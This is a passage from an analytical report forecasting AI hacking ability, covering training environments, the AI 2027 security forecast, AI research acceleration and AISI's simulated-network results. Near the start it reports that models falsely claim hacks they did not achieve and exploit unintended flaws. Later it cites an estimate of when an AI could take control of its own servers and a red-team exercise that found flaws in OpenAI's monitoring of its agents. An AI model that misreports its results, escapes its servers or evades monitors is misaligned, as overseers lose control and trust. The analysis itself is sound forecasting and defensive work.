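Reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the designer wanted. Brumley reports that models readily claim to have hacked something when they have not, so the checking program has to run the attack itself. In Lee and Brumley's checks, a model can freely alter its own copy of V8, but the checking program uses separate copies that the model cannot touch. To prove that it can read protected memory, the model must return a random number that the checking program has just put there. The test runs several times with the memory arranged differently, so a memorised answer fails.

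Even an accurate check can reward the wrong skill. A model can keep finding the easiest flaw if every crash earns the same reward, and it never learns to search if the task description gives the flaw's location. Designers can't remove all the unintended flaws, because they don't know about all of them. Brumley says that half of the hand-made programs in a hacking contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, contained flaws their designers had not noticed, although designing the contest cost $60 million.

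Brumley's solution is to ask for all the flaws in a program and score the answer on recall and precision. Recall is the share of the program's known flaws that the model finds, including any new ones it proves. Precision is the share of its submissions that are real flaws. Brumley says the two are multiplied together but doesn't give a full formula. Suppose the reward is their product and the program has ten flaws. A model that reports one real flaw and stops gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A model that submits 100 guesses and finds all ten flaws also gets 0.1 (1 × 0.1). A model that submits ten reports, eight of which identify different real flaws, gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

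Some apparent cheating is useful evidence for a forecaster. In ExploitGym, 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 captured secrets and 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 came through a flaw other than the intended one. Usually the model had noticed a more powerful flaw nearby. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for another. Switching flaws defeats the purpose of a task meant to teach one particular flaw, but a real attacker would not care which flaw worked. False claims of success are not useful evidence, because they raise the score without any gain in ability.

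### From the copy to the real target

Skill at exploiting known flaws may not carry over to unknown ones. People may have found the known flaws first because those were easier to find. ExploitGym also gave the models an input that triggered the flaw, and the V8 study gave them the patch, so neither study measures the whole job of finding a flaw and then exploiting it.

There is some evidence that the skill carries over. The models that found their own way into ExploitGym's programs were doing part of that job, although they may have remembered some flaws in older software. GPT-5.4 built a working exploit for a V8 flaw reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. This took 71 minutes and cost about $16, but the exploit failed when Wang and colleagues turned on the defences. In the V8 study, Mythos Preview exploited two flaws for which Brumley's team knew of no working public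 exploit. The team's expert had doubted that one of them was exploitable on the type of processor in the test.

The V8 study also suggests that stronger models are less tied to familiar kinds of flaw. The public models could build parts of an exploit for some flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs, but not for any flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds. All this evidence makes it unlikely that the models only repeat what they have memorised, but it can't show how much of their broader skill came from training environments.

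The lack of live defenders is a more serious problem. In a container, a failed attack sets the attacker back a few seconds. If an exploit works one time in ten, an attacker who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real system, if each failure has an even chance of alerting somebody who then blocks the attacker, the chance of ever succeeding is 18%.

An attacker who has a copy of the software can avoid some of this risk by perfecting the exploit in private. Private testing doesn't help with things that exist only at the target, such as its passwords, network layout and monitoring. Most of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 also did not start with a software flaw. Results from training on vulnerable programs are therefore good evidence about AI's ability to break widely used software, but weaker evidence about its ability to break into a particular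 company. Simulated networks come closer to testing the latter.

### A higher level or a faster rate

Training environments might give AI a one-time improvement at hacking, for instance by teaching models to use the tools properly and not to give up too soon. This would raise the level of the forecast's trend line. New and harder environments might instead give each generation of models a further gain, which would make the line steeper. As with measurement errors, a change in slope would matter most for distant targets.

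A single new model isn't enough to distinguish a one-off gain from faster progress. Suppose the best model has a one-hour horizon, and the best horizon has been doubling every six months. A year later, the best model has a horizon of 16 hours instead of the expected four. The extra fourfold gain may be a one-off, or the horizon may now be doubling every three months.

| Months from the start | Old trend | One-off fourfold gain | Doubling every three months |
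|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 18 | 8 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours |
| 24 | 16 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 256 hours | 4,096 hours |

The AI reaches a 256-hour target after three years if the gain was a one-off and after two years if the rate has changed. AISI faced the same uncertainty after testing Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A growing supply of environments does not guarantee faster improvement. Returns to practice usually diminish, so each further gain of equal size may require doubling the number of environments. A developer that has 200,000 environments and adds 10,000 a month, about the scale Bugcrowd describes, would double its collection in 20 months. The next doubling would take 40 months and the one after that 80. To keep improvement from slowing, the supply would have to grow exponentially or the environments would have to get better.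 Models that find new flaws could make this possible if enough of those flaws are hard for the next model to exploit.

Forecasters also risk counting the same gains twice. AISI's estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November to 4.7 in February. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training environments caused the entire fall. The February rate of 0.21 doublings a month would then already include 0.09 from training environments. A forecaster who added another 0.09 for them would get a doubling time of 3.3 months. For a target six doublings away, this double counting would shorten the forecast from 28 months to 20.

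The measured trend already includes the effect of training environments up to the date of its last model, so it needs correcting only if their supply and quality start improving at a different pace. Bugcrowd's launch came three months after AISI's February estimate, but the company says developers were already using its environments by then, so the launch may not have changed the pace. Until somebody publishes a comparison of the same model with and without this training, it makes sense to forecast from the measured rate and treat faster growth as a separate scenario.

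## The AI 2027 security forecast checked against events

One published forecast includes faster growth. Dean wrote it in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress through the end of 2027 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The supplement follows a fictional company that represents the leading US developer and gives dated estimates for both sides of the capability-security gap, namely how well the company's best internal model can hack and how well the company protects that model from theft. Jacob Steinhardt's earlier GPT-2030 forecast described a successor to GPT-4 that would be superhuman at programming, hacking and persuasion by 2030. Dean's forecast is easier to check because it includes figures for December 2025 and December 2026.

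### Team hours and Cybench

Dean measures hacking ability with a "hacking horizon". An AI has a hacking horizon of T if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals time T, at no more than the team's cost. The time horizons in earlier sections count one expert's hours, so they are not directly comparable to Dean's. Dean converts team time to individual time by multiplying by five.

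The starting figures come from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag problems from four professional competitions. The fastest team on each problem took between 2 minutes and 25 hours. Dean fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to AI scores on Cybench and extended the curve until it reached 100%, in December 2026.

Dean used two guesses to convert a Cybench score into a hacking horizon. Competition problems are more clearly defined than real jobs, so Dean assumed that an AI that solves nearly all of them would solve about half of real hacking tasks of similar length. Dean then divided the length by five, because every competition problem has a solution, while a team on a real job might try about five approaches before one works. Cybench's hardest problem is 25 hours long, so a perfect score becomes a hacking horizon of 5 hours.

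The division by five is the less certain guess. If the right divisor were two or ten, a perfect score would mean a horizon of 12.5 or 2.5 hours. At the forecast's growth rate for 2026, that would shift the dates by five or six months.

### RAND's five security levels

Dean measured defence on a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which grades a system by the strongest attacker it can withstand. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. In Dean's version, a company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing the weights within two months.

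| Level | Attacker | Budget | People and time | Rough hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | One person, several days | 30 |
| 2 | Professional hackers | $10,000 | One person, several weeks | 160 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, insiders | $1 million | About 10 people, several months | 6,700 |
| 4 | State agencies, ordinary operations | $10 million | About 100 people, a year | 200,000 |
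| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | $1 billion | About 1,000 people, several years | 6 million |

The last column is this report's estimate, not RAND's. It assumes full-time work for four days, four weeks, four months, one year and three years. The true figures could easily differ by a factor of three, and a state can also buy things that hours of hacking can't replace, such as insiders. But this is the simplest way to use the levels in the crossing formula. Above level 2, each step up multiplies the required effort by 30 to 40, or about five doublings.

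### The forecast in figures

The table shows Dean's figures for the leading US company, with the doubling times they imply. The research speed-up is the forecast's estimate of how many times faster AI makes AI research.

| Date | Hacking horizon | Doubling time since previous date | Security of weights | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | – | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 5.2 months | 2.7 | 1.3 |
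| December 2026 | 5 hours | 4.6 months | 3.3 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 1.8 months | 3.8 | 5 |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 1.0 month | 4.3 | 25 |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 0.4 months | 5 | 1,000 |

Until the end of 2026, the forecast simply extrapolates a trend, with doubling times close to the 4.7 months that AISI later measured. Once Cybench has no harder problems left, Dean assumes that hacking ability keeps rising with the speed of AI research, and the horizon grows 40,000-fold in a year. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would grow about sixfold. Nearly all of the late-2027 figures therefore come from the assumed research speed-up.

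Ten security specialists polled by Dean estimated that an AI could take control of its own servers at a hacking horizon of roughly 3,000 hours, a little over nine doublings from 5 hours. The forecast has AI reaching that horizon in October 2027, while steady growth at 4.7 months per doubling would take until about mid-2030.

The security figures rise almost as steeply. By the rough conversion above, the effort needed to breach the company's security doubles about every four months in 2025 and 2026, slightly faster than the hacking horizon, and about every six weeks in 2027. By the end of 2027, the AI can handle tasks that would take an individual about 1 million hours, and the company can withstand attacks requiring about 6 million. The AI's hacking ability therefore never catches up with the company's security in the forecast, although the gap narrows from more than nine doublings to fewer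 than three. If security stayed at its December 2026 level, the AI would match it in October 2027.

In AI 2027, China steals the leading model's weights in early 2027. The theft doesn't require AI cyber capability to overtake security, because a state agency can already beat a company below security level 4 with ordinary staff.

### Cybench scores arrived early

The forecast underestimated progress on Cybench. It predicted a score of 80% for December 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives 89% for Opus 4.5, which came out that November. Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.6 scored 100%, both in February 2026. A logistic curve through Dean's 40% for 2024 and 80% for 2025 reaches 89% in about May 2026 and 96% in December 2026. By that measure, AI was about five months ahead of the forecast in November and ten months ahead by February.

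Dean and Anthropic used slightly different conditions. Dean allowed ten submissions per problem, while Anthropic reports the success rate of single attempts, which is a stricter test. But Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 problems, and Dean also required the AI to cost no more than people. AI World describes Opus 4.6's 100% differently, as the share of problems it solved at least once in 30 attempts. Even if that is right, Mythos Preview solved every problem on every attempt in April, eight months before the forecast date.

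A high Cybench score is also weaker evidence than it was in 2024, because models have probably seen many of the published solutions. Cybench measures only offence, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that capture-the-flag tests don't measure how AI helps defenders.

### Measured horizons were closer to the forecast

If Dean's conversion were right, a perfect Cybench score in February 2026 would mean a 5-hour hacking horizon, or 25 hours of one expert's work. Lyptus measured that month's leading models at about 3 hours, and The Decoder reports 10.5 hours for one of them with a larger token budget. Solving all of Cybench therefore seems to have required less general hacking skill than Dean expected, and the forecast's dates for the horizon were more accurate than its dates for the test.

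The next table compares them month by month, using steady growth between Dean's dates.

| Date | Forecast, team time | Forecast, one expert's time | Measured, one expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 22 minutes | 1.9 hours | 6 minutes (Peters); about 70 minutes (from Lyptus's trend) |
| February 2026 | 67 minutes | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours; 10.5 with a larger token budget (Lyptus) |
| April 2026 | 91 minutes | 7.6 hours | at least 8 hours (AISI, Mythos Preview) |

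Multiplying by five assumes that a team divides its work perfectly. Real teams don't, so a task that takes five people an hour might take one of them only three hours. But Dean's team consists of top professionals, and an ordinary expert would be slower. The first error makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, and each could be a factor of two.

Given that much uncertainty, the forecast was about right until early 2026. The only result far below it is Peters's 6-minute horizon in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which is probably too low. Peters and Lyptus both used Cybench tasks, and the forecast also started from Cybench, so neither study is a fully independent check on it.

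Mythos Preview then moved ahead of the forecast. Its 50% horizon could be well above 8 hours, given its perfect results on AISI's longest tasks. The forecast for December 2026 is 5 team hours, or 25 hours for one expert. No published horizon is available to compare with that figure, but AI has beaten Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which suggests that progress is at least on schedule.

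The forecast underestimated China. Dean's figures put the leading Chinese company about ten months behind its US rival in February 2026. In Lyptus's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5 was only 5.7 months behind the leading models. Companies in both countries probably had stronger unreleased models, so the actual gap may have been different.

### Is AI research speeding up?

The figures for 2027 depend on AI making AI research much faster. For most of 2026 this looked like one of the scenario's weaker predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in February and found that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The boost AI gave to software research was behind schedule, mainly because they had overestimated its initial size.

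METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

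The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

Multiplying the extra 0.9 by 80% and adding the baseline of 1 gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the same number and place it five months ahead of AI 2027. Their co-author Dean had forecast a speed-up of 2 for December 2026, and 1.7 looks slightly behind that forecast.

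However, METR's number covers all progress, including progress from more computing power, while AI 2027's covers only progress from better methods. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of progress through better methods alone would require them to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. By the same reasoning, a 1.7-fold overall speedup requires methods to improve about 2 to 2.4 times as fast, which matches or slightly exceeds Dean's forecast.

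This is good evidence that AI research has sped up, but weak evidence of how much. Estimates from the index range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the method of analysis. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. If 1.4 is right and AI caused the same share of the speed-up, methods are improving only about 1.5 or 1.6 times as fast, and events are roughly six months behind Dean's schedule.

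Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The missing evidence might strengthen the case, as Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to imply in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but readers would have to trust METR's judgement on that.

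Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raises the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate. AISI had been unable to say whether Mythos Preview was a one-off, but the unreleased models' scores suggest a lasting change, at least for Anthropic's models in general.

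### What a doubled pace does to the 2027 figures

AISI's 4.7-month doubling time is based mostly on the period before the acceleration, so halving it is a reasonable way to apply METR's result to hacking. The table starts from the forecast's figure of 5 hours for December 2026.

| Date | Doubling every 4.7 months | Twice as fast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 9 hours | 16 hours | 24 hours |
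| August 2027 | 16 hours | 53 hours | 400 hours |
| December 2027 | 29 hours | 172 hours | 200,000 hours |

If the horizon grows at twice the old pace, it reaches 3,000 hours in about autumn 2028, almost two years earlier than with steady growth but a year later than the forecast. METR's result therefore supports faster growth, but not the last rows of Dean's table, which require the doubling rate to rise about tenfold from its 2026 level.

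April 2027 will be a weak test because the three figures for that month are within a factor of three of each other, a spread not much larger than the measurement error that ErnestScribbler found possible in METR's horizons. August will be a much better test if anyone still has tasks long enough to measure a 400-hour horizon.

Whether the speed-up keeps growing depends partly on what limits research. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour:

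rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

In this model, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra thinks the current labour multiple may be about ten, because people find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about twelve times. Improving methods ten times as fast with no extra computing power would take 100 times the labour in the model, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

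A company might run that many copies of a model, though it could not hire that many researchers. Each better model would do more research and help produce a still better one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

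A tenfold speed-up by late 2027 is possible on this evidence, but the evidence comes from a single company and shows a speed-up of only about two times. The forecasters, Lifland and colleagues, give this evidence more weight. They now think an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the one METR's results imply had less than a 4% chance under their most aggressive model. Their views could move as far in the other direction if the next assessment shows less progress than they expect.

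### Security is much harder to grade

Dean expected the leading US company to reach security level 3.3 by December 2026, strong enough to stop a crime syndicate but not a state. Dean put companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at about level 2 at the end of 2024. Roughly 1,000 employees could work with the model weights, which made insiders hard to guard against.

There is little public evidence of how far they have come. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that if a US company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. This fits level 3.3, but it would fit 2.5 just as well, and it comes from the same forecasters. Bot Mutiny also mentions a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents.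 OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems. The exercise tested monitoring, not protection against theft, so it doesn't show where OpenAI falls on RAND's scale either.

The uncertainty matters because the levels are far apart. A forecaster who can't tell whether a company is at level 2.5 or 3.5 is unsure of its required effort by about five doublings, which is about two years of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. The measured horizons for early 2026 differ by much less.

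Dean's own polls suggest that the forecast's path to level 5 by December 2027 also looks optimistic. In one, 15 of 27 specialists said a government could not bring a leading AI project to level 5 in under six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and had a budget of more than $100 billion. Six said it could. In a later poll, ten participants gave a 41.5% chance that a very large US data centre would reach level 5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate because the scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement than the participants were probably assuming. Neither poll rules out level 5 in a year of extreme effort, but nobody has reported an effort on that scale. If AI hacking follows the forecast while security does not, the gap will close sooner than Dean's figures suggest.

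### From hacking to other abilities

Dean links hacking to general ability by assuming that hacking ability is highly correlated with the speed of AI research, and the forecast uses research speed to predict hacking ability. Someone who wants to learn about advanced AI from hacking results has to reason the other way, from hacking to research. This works only if hacking ability rarely improves unless AI research also speeds up.

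There is decent evidence that hacking ability usually improves along with other skills. Hackers, programmers and researchers all have to read unfamiliar code, form plans, run experiments and recover from mistakes. AI has also improved at similar rates in hacking and in software engineering, which UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls related but broader. Mythos Preview's system card describes a striking leap on many different tests, not only hacking ones.

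Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. If Anthropic's general progress had run at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025, the company would have been about five months ahead of its old trend across all kinds of tests by April. General improvement could therefore account for most of this lead in hacking. The comparison is rough because the two indexes use different tests and different past trends.

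But both indexes consist mostly of tasks whose answers a program can check, and such tasks are unusually easy to train on, as the previous section explained for hacking. Models do worse where success is harder to define. Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

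Designing a useful evaluation is part of AI research, so this weakness matters for the forecast. A company can get a large speed-up while people still choose what to work on, as Anthropic apparently has. But with a thousandfold speed-up, people would have almost no time to choose, so AI would need good research judgement as well as technical skill.

If developers can train hacking separately, AI could reach Dean's hacking figures without the research speed-up that is supposed to produce them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI research is accelerating as AI 2027 describes. The chance of a 400-hour hacking horizon by August 2027 is 80% if it is, and 5% if it isn't and hacking can't improve without that acceleration. Seeing a 400-hour horizon would then raise the 30% to 87%. But if companies could get there by training on hacking alone, and the chance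 without acceleration was therefore 40% instead of 5%, the same result would raise the 30% only to 46%.

The forecaster would learn more from tests of research judgement. If models that reach a 400-hour hacking horizon also start to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, training on hacking alone would be a poor explanation for both abilities.

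## Simulated company networks: from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

A simulated network, or cyber range, checks a forecast more directly than a test score does. Researchers build one, give it to every model, and record which model first breaks it. AISI reported results on three cyber ranges in 2026, and by December AI models had solved all three.

### What a range adds to single tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, a model usually gets one program and looks for one way in. AISI's ranges are networks of machines and services that experts arrange so that an attack takes many steps in sequence. The model has to plan a route, use what it learns on one machine to attack another, and recover when something fails.

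In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors.

Ranges also take many more tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, 40 times the cap in its time-horizon tests, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a low score may only mean the model ran out of tokens. An attacker who spends more on tokens may therefore be able to solve a range that no model has solved.

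### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the builders left a route for it to find. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

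| Range | Model | Reported | Solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | none | – |
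| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |

With only ten attempts, the difference could be chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still solve it at least three more times than the older one in about one of every eight comparisons. The Cooling Tower results make a real improvement more likely. AISI points out that capabilities can change noticeably without a company releasing a new model, which complicates plotting ability against release dates.

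The 20-hour estimate allows a rough check on the crossing formula. If Lyptus's recent trend continues from February 2026, the 50% horizon reaches 20 hours in about May 2027 starting from 3.1 hours, or in about July 2026 starting from 10.5 hours, the figure with a larger token budget. The newer Mythos Preview was solving the range in most attempts by May 2026, so the forecast was about a year late with the smaller budget and about two months late with the larger one. The closer match is probably partly luck, because the 20 hours are an estimate and AISI allowed ten times as many tokens as Lyptus's larger budget.

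### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It is meant to test whether a model can find and use a route into a company network with an expert-reviewed design (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

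The range took five months to design, build and secure. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Its defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that automatically blocked suspicious activity on individual machines.

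AISI tested three OpenAI models, giving each a goal and no instructions on how to reach it.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, so a bigger token budget doesn't explain the success.

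Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. It says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework.

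Schechter's "cost to break" for Zero Energy is now probably a few hundred dollars at most for someone who has such a model without its safeguards and starts from the same point as the models did. That is within the budget of an amateur on RAND's scale.

The result is harder to express in hours. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Thesis9 objects to some news coverage that compared the five-hour run with the five months of building, because building a network and attacking it are different jobs. Without an estimate of how long skilled people would take to break in, Zero Energy can't provide a value for S in the crossing formula.

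### Why a target can fall suddenly

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and never solved the range, while GPT-6 Astra solved it every time a run finished. Ability can grow smoothly and still produce a jump like this if the target takes many steps. Suppose a model succeeds at each of n steps with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. Then

chance of finishing = pⁿ

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
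|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 12% | 3% |
| 95% | 36% | 19% |
| 99% | 82% | 72% |

From the first row to the last, the success rate per step rises by less than a quarter, but the chance of finishing 20 steps rises about seventyfold.

The April results on The Last Ones fit this model fairly well. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed an average of 22. If every step is equally hard, those averages imply success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step, which would give Opus 4.6 a 22% chance of finishing and Mythos Preview a 46% chance. In 10 attempts each, Opus 4.6 never finished and Mythos Preview finished 3 times, somewhat less often than predicted, perhaps because the later steps were harder.

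Single tasks may reveal little about the difference. In Irregular's own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on tasks that simulate network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. These tasks are not steps in Zero Energy, but a model that succeeds at 85% of steps would finish a chain of 20 about 4% of the time.

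Even so, the jump on Zero Energy looks too sharp for this formula alone. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. On a 20-step target, a 78% success rate requires succeeding at almost 99% of steps, while a 10% success rate requires about 89%. Going from 10% to 78% therefore means cutting the failure rate per step by a factor of nine.

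Retries make the change sharper. In a range, a model that fails a step usually loses only time. Suppose a model can try each of 20 steps three times, and the tries are independent. A model that succeeds on 50% of tries would finish all 20 steps in 7% of attempts, while one that succeeds on 80% would finish in 85%. With only one try at each step, the better model would finish about 1% of the time.

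Alternatively, the same obstacle may have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower this way, getting stuck in the ordinary office IT part. Zero Energy had no planted route, so its obstacle may have been the need for original research, which AISI saw only from the Astra models. Two other explanations would make the jump less impressive. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol is also now the name of OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so the jump may partly reflect a difference between product lines rather than progress over time.

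The explanations have different consequences for a forecast. If success depends on many steps, the average number of steps completed gives some warning, as when Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones before any model had finished it. If success depends on one hard discovery, the average can stay flat until a model makes the discovery, then jump to the last step. A forecaster with only a list of solved and unsolved ranges can't tell which explanation is right.

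### How far the result applies to real companies

AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. OpenAI normally trains and filters its models so that they refuse or limit help with hacking, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. The tests therefore show what the model can do without these protections. An ordinary user would first have to get past them, so they limit who can attack more than what an attack could achieve.

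It may also limit attackers only for a while. An open-weight model's owner can remove its safeguards, and the best open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by about four to six months on hacking tasks. If that lag holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and May 2027. These dates are rough, because AISI cautions that the lag it measured cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

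The lack of a security team is probably the biggest reason for doubt. Zero Energy had automatic defences, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. If a real team had a 5% chance of stopping the intruder in each hour, it would stop the fastest run 24% of the time, a median GPT-6.2 Astra run 55% of the time and a median GPT-6 Astra run 89% of the time. Speed therefore helps the attacker, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra. A team would also make retries dangerous, and retries may account for much of the models' success.

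There is little sign that the models have become better at hiding, the ability that matters most against a live team. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's tests of avoiding detection and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though Astra always solved Zero Energy and Sol never did. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Zero Energy was hardened too, so a network can evidently meet many recognised standards and still fall well short of the strongest defences.

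The setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. AISI therefore treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold. The result provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. The error matters less than it first appears, though, because The Last Ones also started from inside, and real attackers have several ways of getting that far, including phoning an employee. The next version of Zero Energy will test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

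Other differences from real networks point in both directions:

- AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well inside the simulation. That could matter a lot, since standard defences stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits in ExploitGym.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A well-run company would have installed at least some of these before the November tests, but many companies would not.
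- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. This left the models fewer ways in, but also less to search.
- The models had no internet access and no human help, and a real attacker could have both. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

Zero Energy is strong evidence of danger to a company where an intruder has a foothold and nobody is watching, which must describe many small firms at night. It is much weaker evidence of danger to a bank whose staff monitor its network around the clock. RAND argues that tests now need active defenders, but notes that such tests are far more complex and expensive to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. The results would also be harder to compare over time, because a model could do worse one year just by facing a better team.

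The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as AISI's results, without waiting for such a test. In it, Peter Haigh wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours. Cutting exposure makes it harder to get a foothold, the stage that Zero Energy did not test, but it is still a reasonable response because a foothold becomes more dangerous if an AI can do the rest for $168. Patching within hours is much harder, given how long many organisations take now.

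### What the builders expected

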